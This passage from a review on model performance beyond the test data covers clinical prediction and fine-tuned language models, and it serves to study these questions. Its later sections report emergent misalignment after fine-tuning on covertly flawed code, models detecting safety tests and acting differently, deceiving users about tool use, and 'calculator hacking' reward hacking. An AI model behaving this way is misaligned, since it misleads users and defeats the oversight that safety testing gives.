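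One way to do this is entropy balancing, which *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (Sheng, Sun and Huang, 2026) adapts for transferring results between populations. Entropy balancing chooses the most equal weights for the old cases that make their weighted averages match the new site's averages. The paper's method estimates the average of an outcome. To estimate accuracy, the clinic would record each test message as 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the second clinic reported only that 60% of its messages were complex, entropy balancing would give the same weights as before, 0.5 and 3, and the same estimate of 84%.

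Averages don't show how often two traits occur together, and accuracy may depend on that. Suppose instead that the model is right on 60% of complex messages from older patients and on 96% of all others. The second clinic reports that 60% of its messages are complex and 50% come from older patients. Complex messages from older patients could then make up 10% to 50% of the total, so accuracy could be anywhere from 78% to 92%. Entropy balancing would return a single figure with no indication of this range.

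Sheng and colleagues show that entropy balancing gives the right answer in large samples if either the outcome or the logarithm of the correct weights is a weighted sum of the reported characteristics. They also propose a method that allows other forms for the weights, and a statistical test of the chosen form. The new method can still estimate only a few unknowns from a few averages, and like the other methods, it assumes stability.

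El-Hay, Reps and Yanover (2023), in *Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics*, tested a related method against real outcomes. They used models that predict five conditions, including fractures and seizures, in people taking medication for depression. They trained each model on one of five American health databases, estimated its performance on the others from summary statistics, and then measured its actual performance on those databases.

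For most models with about 85 predictors, the estimated AUC was closer to the actual AUC than the internal AUC was. Estimates of the Brier score were very accurate. The results were less reliable for models that used only age and sex, where the estimated AUC was sometimes further from the actual AUC than the internal AUC was. In some of those cases, the method gave no estimate for the larger model because the databases seemed to overlap too little, a problem that was not apparent from age and sex alone.

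This evidence is encouraging, but El-Hay and colleagues used statistics split by outcome, such as how common high blood pressure was among patients who later had a fracture and among those who did not. Someone at the new site must therefore already have recorded the outcomes. These statistics let the method adjust for some changes in how the inputs relate to the outcome, which methods based on inputs alone cannot do. El-Hay and colleagues recommend the method for comparing candidate models and ruling out poor ones early, and expect that a real external validation will still be necessary eventually.

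### Why free text is harder

So far, each message has been one of two kinds. But the model's input is the full text, and almost no message at the second clinic will match one from the first word for word. The clinics therefore have to compare some summary of the text, and a summary that makes one condition easier to meet tends to make the other harder.

With a coarse summary such as simple or complex, overlap is easy to establish but stability is doubtful. If complex messages mention two symptoms at the first clinic and six at the second, the model may do much worse than 76% on them. A finer summary makes stability more plausible, but the test set soon becomes too small to cover every kind of message. Twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether the message mentions pain or a medicine, have more than a million possible combinations, and a test set of 1,000 messages can cover at most 0.1% of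 them. Many combinations will never occur in practice, but the clinics cannot tell from 1,000 messages which of the missing ones will occur at the second clinic.

A classifier that tells the clinics apart avoids counting combinations, but free text can make its task too easy. If every message at the second clinic ends with that clinic's name, the classifier can separate the two collections perfectly. The old messages then have weights near zero, and the calculation fails even if the messages are otherwise alike. If the separation is slightly less than perfect, a few old messages dominate the estimate. For example, if the classifier gives one of them a 99% chance of coming from the second clinic, its weight is 99 and it accounts for about a tenth of the estimate.

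The clinics could remove the names before training the classifier. That is safe only if the names do not affect the model's accuracy, and a model can come to rely on that kind of text, as the phone footer described earlier shows. If the classifier fails to separate the clinics, that is not conclusive either, because it may be too weak to detect a difference that matters. Steingrimsson and colleagues (2023) note that overlap is testable in principle but hard to test with many inputs.

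As a partial check, the clinic can look for individual messages that are unlike anything in the old data, as Azizmalayeri and colleagues did for heart patients. It could use the share of such messages as a rough estimate of the untested share when calculating the range. This estimate would depend on the clinic's cut-off for "unlike", and a message can look familiar but still be of a kind that the model handles badly.

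Having to estimate the weights also puts a mathematical limit on what any method can guarantee. In *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022) studied methods that return a set of possible answers, which should include the true one at least, say, 95% of the time. They proved that if a method must reach that rate with 95% confidence for every possible shift in the inputs, its sets are almost useless. For a numerical outcome, almost any given value would have to be in the set for at least 90% of new cases. This is true for any fixed amount of data, even if stability and overlap both hold.

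Qiu and colleagues therefore settle for a guarantee that becomes accurate only as the amount of data grows. Their method worked as intended in simulations and on data from South Africa, where they used data from urban and rural communities to predict HIV risk in communities on the edges of cities. They highlight one difference between those populations, the local prevalence of HIV, which is a single variable with six levels. Two collections of patient messages can differ in far more ways, so the clinics would need much more data to rely on the same guarantee.

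## What happens to fine-tuned language models outside their test data

Nobody can reliably calculate how well a language model will do on a different collection of free text, so the main evidence comes from testing fine-tuned models on new collections. Most of these studies test at only one other site, so they can't measure variation between sites as the cardiovascular registry does. The loss in performance ranges from almost none to severe, and a model's in-house score is a poor predictor of how large it will be.

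### Results at a second site

In *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eleven open language models to find mentions of psychiatric symptoms and related concepts in Spanish clinical notes. They trained all eleven on the same 1,477 notes from a hospital in Manizales, Colombia, then tested them on 358 other notes from that hospital and 309 notes from a psychiatric hospital in another part of the country.

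They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV / (sensitivity + PPV)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all 97 concepts in this comparison, so a rare symptom counts as much as a common one.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Macro-F1 at home | Macro-F1 at second hospital | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
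| Mistral-7B | 7 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Llama3-8B | 8 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Aya-8B | 8 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-nemo | 12 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-small | 24 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| Aya-35B | 35 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 × 7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Llama3-70B | 70 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.04 |

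The four smallest models lost 0.13 on average and the other seven lost 0.05. The rank correlation between size and loss was −0.91. This pattern was not visible in the home scores. Like the underspecified models described earlier, Llama3-8B, Aya-8B and Mixtral-8x7B tied on the internal test, all scoring 0.83, but they scored 0.70, 0.74 and 0.81 at the second hospital.

A fall in F1 can be hard to interpret because PPV depends on prevalence. The message clinic's model has an F1 of 0.92 on its balanced test set, but 0.53 on an inbox where 5% of messages are urgent, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In Colombia, the models lost mostly sensitivity, which a change in prevalence alone doesn't affect. Qwen2.5-7B's average sensitivity fell from 0.76 to 0.58, while its PPV fell only from 0.89 to 0.82. The models missed more concepts at the second hospital, perhaps because clinicians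 there describe them differently.

Part of the loss may have occurred because the two test sets drew on different sections of the record. But one team of clinicians labelled both sets, so the drop could be larger at a hospital whose own staff defined the symptoms differently.

The model that does best on in-house data may do worse on data from elsewhere. Shi, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models With Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, fine-tuned models to judge whether a child's heart ultrasound report describes clinically significant heart disease. They trained on 71 reports from a children's health system in Atlanta and tested on 641 others from the same system and 113 from Duke. One version of Qwen-2.5-7B also received a long passage of reasoning about each report, written by another model.

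| Version of Qwen-2.5-7B | Accuracy in Atlanta | Accuracy at Duke | 95% confidence interval at Duke |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 92.4% | 82.7% | 75% to 89% |
| Without reasoning | 90.0% | 88.4% | 81% to 93% |

The intervals in the table come from Wilson's formula. Shi and colleagues' intervals measure how much the results varied over ten runs on the same reports, so they leave out the larger uncertainty from having only 113 patients.

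The 5.7-point gap at Duke amounts to about six reports. Both versions read the same reports, so the margin of error for the gap depends on how often their answers differed. If they differed on 20 reports, the margin would be about 7.7 points either way, and the reversal could be due to chance.

The evidence of lost accuracy is stronger for the version with reasoning, which fell 9.7 points, with a margin of error of about 7.3. Case mix explains little of the fall. Significant heart disease was less common at Duke (57% of reports, compared with 71% in Atlanta), but this version's accuracy there would have been 91.3% if its sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same. The same calculation for the version without reasoning predicts 86.0%, slightly less than it achieved. Duke's reports were also much longer (a median of 391 words, compared with 168 in Atlanta), which may have affected the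 reasoning, but nobody tested this.

### When fine-tuned models transfer well

Fine-tuning on local data sometimes improves a model only slightly. In *Generalization in Healthcare AI* (2024), Rahman, Jiang and colleagues studied a model that predicts readmission from clinical notes at four New York hospitals in one health system. Fine-tuning it separately for each hospital raised the AUC by 0.25% to 11.74%, and helped most where data were scarce.

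Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, later tested a newer family of models, Lang1, across cities. They trained Lang1 from scratch on a mixture of internet text and records from NYU Langone Health in New York. They fine-tuned one copy on New York readmissions and another on readmissions at a Boston hospital, then tested both in Boston. The New York copy's AUC was only 1.2 percentage points lower than the Boston copy's.

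Llama-3.2-1B, a general-purpose model of similar size, did 2.5 points better when fine-tuned in New York than when fine-tuned in Boston. Jiang and colleagues think this is because New York had more labelled cases. A hospital with few labelled cases of its own might therefore do better with a model fine-tuned on a large set from elsewhere. But the comparison only shows what Boston data would have added, so the AUC in Boston could still be well below that in New York.

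A fine-tuned model may score lower at a second site because the new cases are harder for any model, so the drop alone does not prove that fine-tuning made it fragile. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, MacBERT, to sort patients' messages to a Chinese online hospital into eight types of request. They then tested it on 497 messages from a nationwide platform, alongside two larger models that they had not fine-tuned, which help show whether the new messages were harder in general. The scores are weighted F1, in which common types of request count for more.

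| Model | Home hospital | National platform | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBERT, fine-tuned | 0.680 | 0.582 | 0.098 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, not fine-tuned | 0.585 | 0.389 | 0.196 |
| HuatuoGPT-II, not fine-tuned | 0.595 | 0.390 | 0.205 |

The larger models had never been trained on the home hospital's labelled messages, so they had no training advantage there. Their lower scores on the new messages suggest that these were harder to classify, or fitted the eight categories less well. The fine-tuned model may have performed better on them because it had learned how the annotators used those categories. The paper's abstract gives HuatuoGPT-II a much lower external score (0.190) than the table does, but the published confidence interval of 0.349 to 0.431 fits the table's figure.

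In *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small medical language models on public datasets, largely from the United States, and tested them on notes from a Pakistani hospital network. The models' F1 for finding medical concepts fell by at least 15%. Fine-tuning on local notes instead raised F1 by 7.5% to 15%. GPT-3.5, which the team had not fine-tuned, scored higher on the Pakistani notes than on the public ones.

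The local data included only 200 notes, a fifth of them for testing, and different people had labelled the public datasets, so some of the loss may reflect differences in labelling. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date. Still, the Chinese and Pakistani results together show that fine-tuned models are neither always more nor always less robust than general ones.

### When users ask for different things

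A chat model can receive unfamiliar prompts even when it stays within the same organisation, because its users change. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) examined this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using a method they call LENS. They took English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of about a million queries that people sent to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. They grouped the prompts by month, place and type of user (when a person started and how often they wrote).

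Researchers fine-tuned three open models on each of 27 sets of prompts and answers, making 81 models. They then tested them in 192 combinations of training and test data, such as training on prompts from Tokyo and testing on prompts from California.

In each combination, GPT-4o judged whether the model or a second one, trained on prompts from the same group as the test prompts, gave the better answer.

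| What differed from the training data | Combinations | Lost to the matching model | Beat the matching model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 56 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 72 | 88% | 1% |

Most of the remaining comparisons were ties. The three loss rates average 73%, which Seegmiller and Preum describe as a large performance drop. A loss rate measures how often the judge preferred the matching model's answers in head-to-head comparisons, so this figure does not mean that accuracy fell by 73%. It also indicates little about how much better those answers were. A model whose answers were always very slightly worse would lose 100% of the comparisons, though users might hardly notice the difference.

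Time had a modest effect. Excluding ties, the older model still won about 46% of comparisons, although it lost more often as the gap in months grew. The design also makes a small effect more likely, because the matching model's training data covered all months up to the test month, including those available to the older model.

The other two results are harder to interpret. On an automatic measure of text similarity, where 1 means no difference, prompts from different types of user scored 0.61 and prompts from different months scored 0.54. The user groups were therefore slightly more alike than the months, yet the loss rate across user groups was twice as high. Better training data in some groups can't explain this, because each pair of groups was tested in both directions. If one group had better data, the model trained on it should have won on the other group's prompts.

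Repeated prompts may explain part of the matching model's advantage. Seegmiller and Preum found that heavy users often sent the same template with small changes. The matching model could therefore have trained on near copies of its test prompts, even though no prompt was in both sets. A medical model benefits in a similar way when one patient's records appear in both the training and test data. Language may also explain some of the difference between places, since one of the study's example prompts from Paris is in French. The study is good evidence that prompts differ between groups and that training on the matching group helps, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

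### Inputs and answers without fixed limits

Unlike a risk model with a fixed list of inputs, a language model accepts any text, so the overlap condition for calculating accuracy in advance is always in doubt. If the language model writes answers instead of returning a risk or a label, someone also has to decide which answers are good.

Automatic scores can badly misjudge whether an answer is correct. For their question-answering task, Hasheminasab and colleagues used two common measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. One of them, ROUGE-L, counts the words in the longest sequence that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. If the reference is "do not stop taking the tablets" and the model answers "stop taking the tablets", all four of the model's words match, as do four of the six reference words, so the combined score for this dangerous advice is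 0.8 out of 1. A correct answer in different words could score close to zero. The models' scores on this task fell by at least 35% on Pakistani notes, but a change of style may account for some of that drop.

Developers increasingly use another language model as the grader, as Seegmiller and Preum did. Such a grader handles paraphrase better but makes errors of its own. Suppose the message clinic's model also drafts replies, and 2% of its drafts contain harmful advice. A grader that catches 90% of harmful drafts and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones would report a rate of 4.7%. If the true rate doubled to 4% at a second clinic, the reported rate would rise only to 6.5%. Because of the false alarms, the doubling would look like an increase of just over a third. The grader's error rates might also change at the second clinic, where patients and staff write differently, so nurses would need to check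 a sample of its judgements there.

### When members of the public ask the questions

If a model advises patients directly, the result depends on what they tell it and how they interpret its reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study led from Oxford. They gave each of 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten written scenarios. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice.

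Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and ran a version in which GPT-4o played the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
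|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o playing a patient, with help from the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People, with help from the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

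During conversations with people, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, compared with about 95% when they had the full scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out necessary information. People also failed to use much of what the models told them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. People named an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

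Small differences in wording could also greatly change the model's advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, but the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. A test that uses only one version of each question would miss this.

Neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients, the usual substitutes for testing with people, predicted how well people did with the models. For some medical conditions, the models answered more than 80% of exam questions correctly, while people using them succeeded less than 20% of the time. Simulated patients did better than people, and their success at naming conditions in each scenario was unrelated to how well people did in it.

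The participants were not ill, and someone with real symptoms might describe them more fully or panic. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. On their own, the tested models chose the right level of care only 56% of the time, which limited how much they could help with that task. But exam questions and simulated patients were poor substitutes for human participants, which is a problem for anyone who uses such tests to approve a newer model.

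The message clinic avoids some of these difficulties because its model only sorts messages for nurses to read. Patients could still affect the model's accuracy, since some may start to describe every problem as urgent once they learn that software ranks the messages.

### Changes on tasks that nobody tested

Fine-tuning adjusts parameters that the model uses for everything, so it can change behaviour outside the intended task, sometimes for the better. Jiang and colleagues found that fine-tuning Lang1 to predict readmission also improved its predictions on four other tasks, including death in hospital and refusal of insurance claims. Training on deaths helped the model to predict length of stay, but not the reverse.

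Fine-tuning can also damage a skill the model already had. Before fine-tuning, the models in the Colombian study could often recognise "TECAR", a local abbreviation for electroconvulsive therapy under anaesthesia. Afterwards, their average F1 for it fell by 0.3, although the term was in the training notes. One version that Frydman-Gani and colleagues trained on artificial notes also started to report concepts outside its list, such as high blood pressure. They found these faults by examining each concept separately, even though macro-F1 had risen for every model.

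Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's general conduct. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the training examples contained the same flawed code but the user had asked for it to teach a security class. The model therefore seems to have learned something broader from the deception than how to write bad code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, later produced similar effects by training on bad medical advice, even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

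These researchers chose harmful training data on purpose, so their results don't show how often ordinary fine-tuning has such effects. A clinic that trains a model on nurses' correct labels has much less reason to worry, especially if the model can only answer "urgent" or "routine". The risk is greater if the clinic later uses the same model to draft replies. The clinic's 1,000 test messages measured only how well the model sorts messages, so they provide no evidence about what it would write to a patient.

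### Predicting behaviour before release

The usual safety tests of chat models have another weakness, which is that a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Suppose a model gives a forbidden kind of answer in 2% of real conversations, but never when it detects a test. If it detects 60% of the test conversations as tests, the measured rate will be 0.8%. Adding more conversations of the same kind would make that figure more precise, but it would still understate the real rate.

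Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to avoid this at OpenAI by testing new models on real conversations. They took anonymised ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A grader model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tool use. After release, the team ran the same checks on real traffic. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

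The models judged traditional evaluations to be tests far more often than they did these replayed conversations, which they judged to be tests about as often as real ones. Held-back real patient messages should have the same advantage over invented ones because they contain few signs of a test.

Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 comparisons. But some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, so even a forecast that repeated the previous model's rates could correlate strongly with the outcome. Williams and colleagues compared their method with this no-change forecast for GPT-5.4, using predictions they had fixed before looking at the results. Their method was closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better on average.

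The method was more useful when rates had changed. It beat the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Over several releases, it correctly predicted the direction of such changes 84% of the time. On the types of forbidden content that OpenAI's older tests also covered, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests.

Williams and colleagues' worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its training scored it. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. To find out why such errors occurred, they replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own period of use with GPT-5.4 itself. Most of the largest errors remained, so a change in what users asked did not cause them. The main cause was that the replay's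 tools did not behave like the real ones. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

This differs from the LENS result, where a change of users seemed to have a very large effect. The two studies measured different things, and ChatGPT's user base probably changes little between releases. An organisation that moves a model from one small group of users to another shouldn't expect the same stability.

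Detecting faults this rare also requires very large tests, as the rule of three implies. A fault that affects 35.2 replies in 100,000 has only a 30% chance of appearing at least once in a test of 1,000 replies.

### Whether the model knows when it is wrong

An organisation could tolerate some loss of accuracy if the model's confidence fell too, because staff could then check the doubtful cases. A model's confidence can be reliable on in-house data. Jiang and colleagues found that Lang1's predicted probabilities closely matched the observed frequencies on all five of its hospital tasks when tested on notes written after its training data.

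Fine-tuned language models can be confident but often wrong on kinds of text they weren't trained on. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, fine-tuned a language model, RoBERTa, to tell machine-written text from human writing. They trained it on nine kinds of text, such as news summaries and restaurant reviews, and tested it on a tenth kind, then repeated this until each kind had been left out once. For 99.4% of the 10,000 test texts, the model put the probability that the text was machine-written below 5% or above 95%. If those probabilities had been right, it would have been wrong on at most 5% of these texts, but it was wrong on 31%.

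Nearly all the harm fell on human writers. The model gave 60% of the human texts at least a 95% probability of being machine-written. Its AUC still averaged 0.934 across the ten kinds of text, because it usually gave machine-written text an even higher score. As with the older risk models, the high AUC did not reveal the very poor calibration.

A rule that sends uncertain cases to staff would have failed here, because only 0.6% of the texts would have gone to a person and the model would have been wrong on almost a third of the rest. The message clinic could check for this by having nurses label some of the messages that its model is most confident about, as well as the doubtful ones.

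Shen and colleagues adapted the detector using ten labelled examples of each class from the new kind of text. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts, the original detector caught 59% of machine-written ones and the adapted version caught 63%. The two combined caught 69%, still below the 80% the original caught on familiar kinds of text.

Developers can also train a model to flag cases with too little information for a firm answer. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, fine-tuned four models to identify clinical notes that do not meet the criteria for a diagnosis. This differs from calibration because the model outputs a verdict on the evidence, not a probability. On notes from the home dataset, the models' accuracy at recognising uncertainty was between 0.59 and 0.66, compared with 0.06 at best before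 fine-tuning. It averaged 0.50 at another institution and 0.47 for diseases absent from the training data. The skill partly transferred, but it was weakest on unfamiliar diseases, where a warning would be most useful.

Patients may treat a model's confident tone as evidence that its answer is right. When Bean and colleagues asked participants to justify their choices, one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A fluent answer can sound just as confident when it is wrong, so an organisation that shows a model's answers to patients needs to measure how often the model's confident answers to its own users are wrong.

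## Tests that come closer to deployment

A test on randomly held-back data would miss most of the failures described so far, because the held-back cases share the training data's scanners, definitions and users. Stronger test designs deliberately change some of those conditions. The table ranks six designs by how closely they resemble real use.

| Design | Test cases | What it estimates | Failures it can reveal | Failures it misses |
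|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Random cases from the training source | Performance on more cases from that source | Overfitting | Any change of place, period or use |
| Split by time | The source's most recent cases | Performance in the next period at the same site | Changes that have already happened | Later changes, other sites |
| Leaving out one site at a time | All cases from each site in turn | Performance at similar sites, and how much it varies | Shortcuts, definitions and case mix peculiar to one site | Anything that all the sites share |
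| External data | Stored cases from a source that supplied no training data | Performance at that source | Peculiarities that the training sites share | Other sites, faults in live data |
| Silent run | Live cases at the deployment site | Performance of the installed system there | Missing or late inputs, wrong file formats | How staff respond |
| Trial of the model in use | Groups working with and without the model | The model's effect on outcomes | Ignored alerts, overreliance, harmful treatment decisions | Other sites, later periods |

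The order is not strict. A silent run tests the system that a site will use, but leaving out one site at a time better shows how much results vary. An organisation can also use several designs in sequence. *Accelerating health system innovation* (2023) describes how Duke's innovation institute tests models on stored cases, then where possible on later patients and at community hospitals, before a silent run.

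Researchers use the stronger designs less often. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 studies. Of these, 24 reported discrimination at internal validation, but only 12 reported it on external data.

### Splitting by time

With a year of labelled messages, the clinic could train its model on the first nine months and test it on the last three. The score would then reflect any new staff, forms or illnesses that arrived in the autumn, but not later changes.

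Collins and colleagues advise against this split when developers are building a model. A model trained on the older cases may not reflect current care, while one trained on the newer cases is tested on past care. Developers can partly avoid the problem by testing on the newest cases and then retraining on all the data, although the released model is then not quite the one they tested. Collins and colleagues also mention the compromise of estimating the predictors' effects from all the data but the overall level of risk from the most recent period.

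### Leaving out one site at a time

Leaving out one site at a time is also called internal-external cross-validation. *A framework for developing, implementing, and evaluating clinical prediction models* (Debray, Moons and colleagues, 2013) credits the approach to Royston and colleagues and extends it to yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose five clinics pool their labelled messages, and each clinic has 500 urgent test messages. The developers train a model on four clinics, test it on the fifth, and repeat this until every clinic has been the test site. They then train the final model on all five.

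| Clinic left out | Urgent messages flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 460 | 92% |
| B | 450 | 90% |
| C | 445 | 89% |
| D | 430 | 86% |
| E | 415 | 83% |

The mean is 88%. If the developers treated the 2,500 urgent messages as one large test, they would report a margin of error of 1.3 percentage points. That margin applies to the average of these five clinics. A rough range for a sixth clinic has to use the spread between them, which has a standard deviation of 3.5 points:

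88 ± 2.78 × 3.5 × √(1 + 1/5) = 88 ± 10.8

A test of the same size at a sixth clinic should therefore give a sensitivity between about 77% and 99%. The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five results give a poor estimate of the spread. With 500 messages per clinic, sampling error contributes only about a sixth of the variance.

The range is reliable only if the sixth clinic resembles the other five. Collins and colleagues, for example, describe a model of how COVID-19 patients deteriorate in hospital. Its developers left out each of nine British regions in turn and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. But all nine regions supplied patients from the same early period of the epidemic, so the test could not show whether the model would still work after vaccination began.

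One unusual site can also dominate the result. *Accounting for symptom heterogeneity can improve neuroimaging models of antidepressant response* (2021) used brain scans to predict who would benefit from electroconvulsive therapy. When the researchers held out one site at a time for testing, performance mostly fell to chance. It recovered when they removed from the data a site whose patients had responded less well to treatment. They kept that site in their main analysis, which was sensible because a new hospital might resemble it.

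Developers also need to decide how a new site will set the model's overall level of risk. Debray and colleagues describe four options: use the average across the original sites, copy the value from the most similar site, calculate it from the new site's prevalence, or estimate it from the new site's own cases. The test should set it the same way the new site will, because a model adjusted to the left-out site's own outcomes will look better calibrated than one that isn't.

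### Five hospitals in Wuhan

*Explainable Multimodal Machine Learning Predicts 90-Day Treatment Failure in Older Patients* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used this design for 1,684 patients aged 65 or over with pelvic fractures caused by weak bones, at five hospitals in Wuhan, China. Treatment failed within 90 days in 18% of them. Failure included lasting pain, unplanned surgery and death. The table shows how well one of the models, a random forest, performed at each left-out hospital.

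| Hospital left out | Patients | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 497 | 0.76 (0.70 to 0.82) | 1.34 |
| B | 405 | 0.73 (0.67 to 0.79) | 1.01 |
| C | 335 | 0.71 (0.65 to 0.77) | 0.85 |
| D | 268 | 0.74 (0.65 to 0.80) | 1.13 |
| E | 179 | 0.73 (0.64 to 0.80) | 0.98 |

The AUCs have a standard deviation of only 0.016, and the formula for a sixth site gives a range of 0.68 to 0.78. That range is too narrow, because the sampling error at each hospital is about 0.034, and chance alone would normally spread the results more than was observed. The true AUCs could differ with a standard deviation of up to about 0.03, which would put the AUC at a sixth, similar hospital between 0.66 and 0.80.

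The results are still informative, because five AUCs this close together would occur less than 1% of the time if AUC varied as much across these hospitals as it does across the typical cardiovascular model's sites (0.055). But all five hospitals are in one city, and three belong to the same university. Wang and colleagues say the test is not an independent external validation.

They also tested the model on later patients at four of the hospitals. Its AUC was 0.76 on these patients, compared with 0.72 in cross-validation on the earlier ones. The O:E ratio ranged from 0.88 to 1.14 between hospitals and from 0.71 to 1.27 between years. The ratio seems to have varied more over time than between hospitals, but an average year had only 28 treatment failures, so chance could explain most of it.

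### Silent runs

Researchers usually clean stored data before testing a model on them. Wang and colleagues, for example, excluded 421 records that had no readable CT scan by the time the model would have made its prediction. A deployed system would need a way to handle such patients. A silent run includes them, and because nobody acts on the output, the model cannot change the outcomes it predicts.

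*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that performed much better on stored data than in a silent run. At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, the model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. Its AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data but 0.50 in the silent run on 523 kidneys, where it flagged every kidney.

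The infants in the silent run were younger, and the balance between left and right kidneys had changed, so the team first added age and side to the model. That raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, which had changed from JPEG to PNG. When the team converted the new images to JPEG, the AUC rose to 0.84.

The team had used the first silent run to repair the model, so that run could no longer serve as an independent test. They retrained the model on both sets of images and ran it silently on another 711 kidneys, where the AUC was 0.92.

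The loss is usually smaller. *DEPLOYR* (2023) reports that 12 models predicting laboratory results generally had AUCs several percentage points lower in silent runs than on stored data. One possible reason is that some inputs that seemed available in the hospital's database had not yet reached the live system when the models ran.

A silent run still requires someone to establish the right answers. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026) found 75 silent evaluations published since 2015. Nearly all reported measures such as the AUC, but far fewer described checking the outputs against what clinicians on site found. The review found no formal guidelines for silent runs. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, the review's team is developing guidance and would like silent runs to become mandatory.

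### Trials of the model in use

A silent run cannot show whether staff would notice an alert, believe it or respond usefully. Testing that requires a trial that compares care with and without the model, such as MetroHealth's randomised study of Epic's sepsis warnings.

Few products have gone through such a trial. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) searched for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025. It linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, and only three had a study of outcomes such as death or readmission. An earlier review, *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024), found that 70 of 86 trials reported a positive main result. That share may overstate how often such trials succeed,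 because researchers may be less likely to publish those that fail.

Trials also need many cases. Suppose the message clinic answers 70% of urgent messages within two hours and hopes the model will raise this to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, it needs about 290 urgent messages in each group. If 5% of messages are urgent, the trial needs about 11,600 messages in total. Randomising whole clinics or shifts, which stops staff from carrying habits between groups, would require more messages.

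### How many cases a test needs

The older rule for external validation is at least 100 cases in the rarer outcome class, and preferably 200. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, reached those figures by repeatedly drawing samples of different sizes from a large dataset and testing six published models on them.

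The rule is simple but often gives too few cases. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, simulated a model of a common outcome and found that with 100 events and 100 non-events, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC was about ±0.07. Estimating calibration precisely often took more than 200 of each. The number needed also depends on how widely the predicted risks are spread, which the rule doesn't include.

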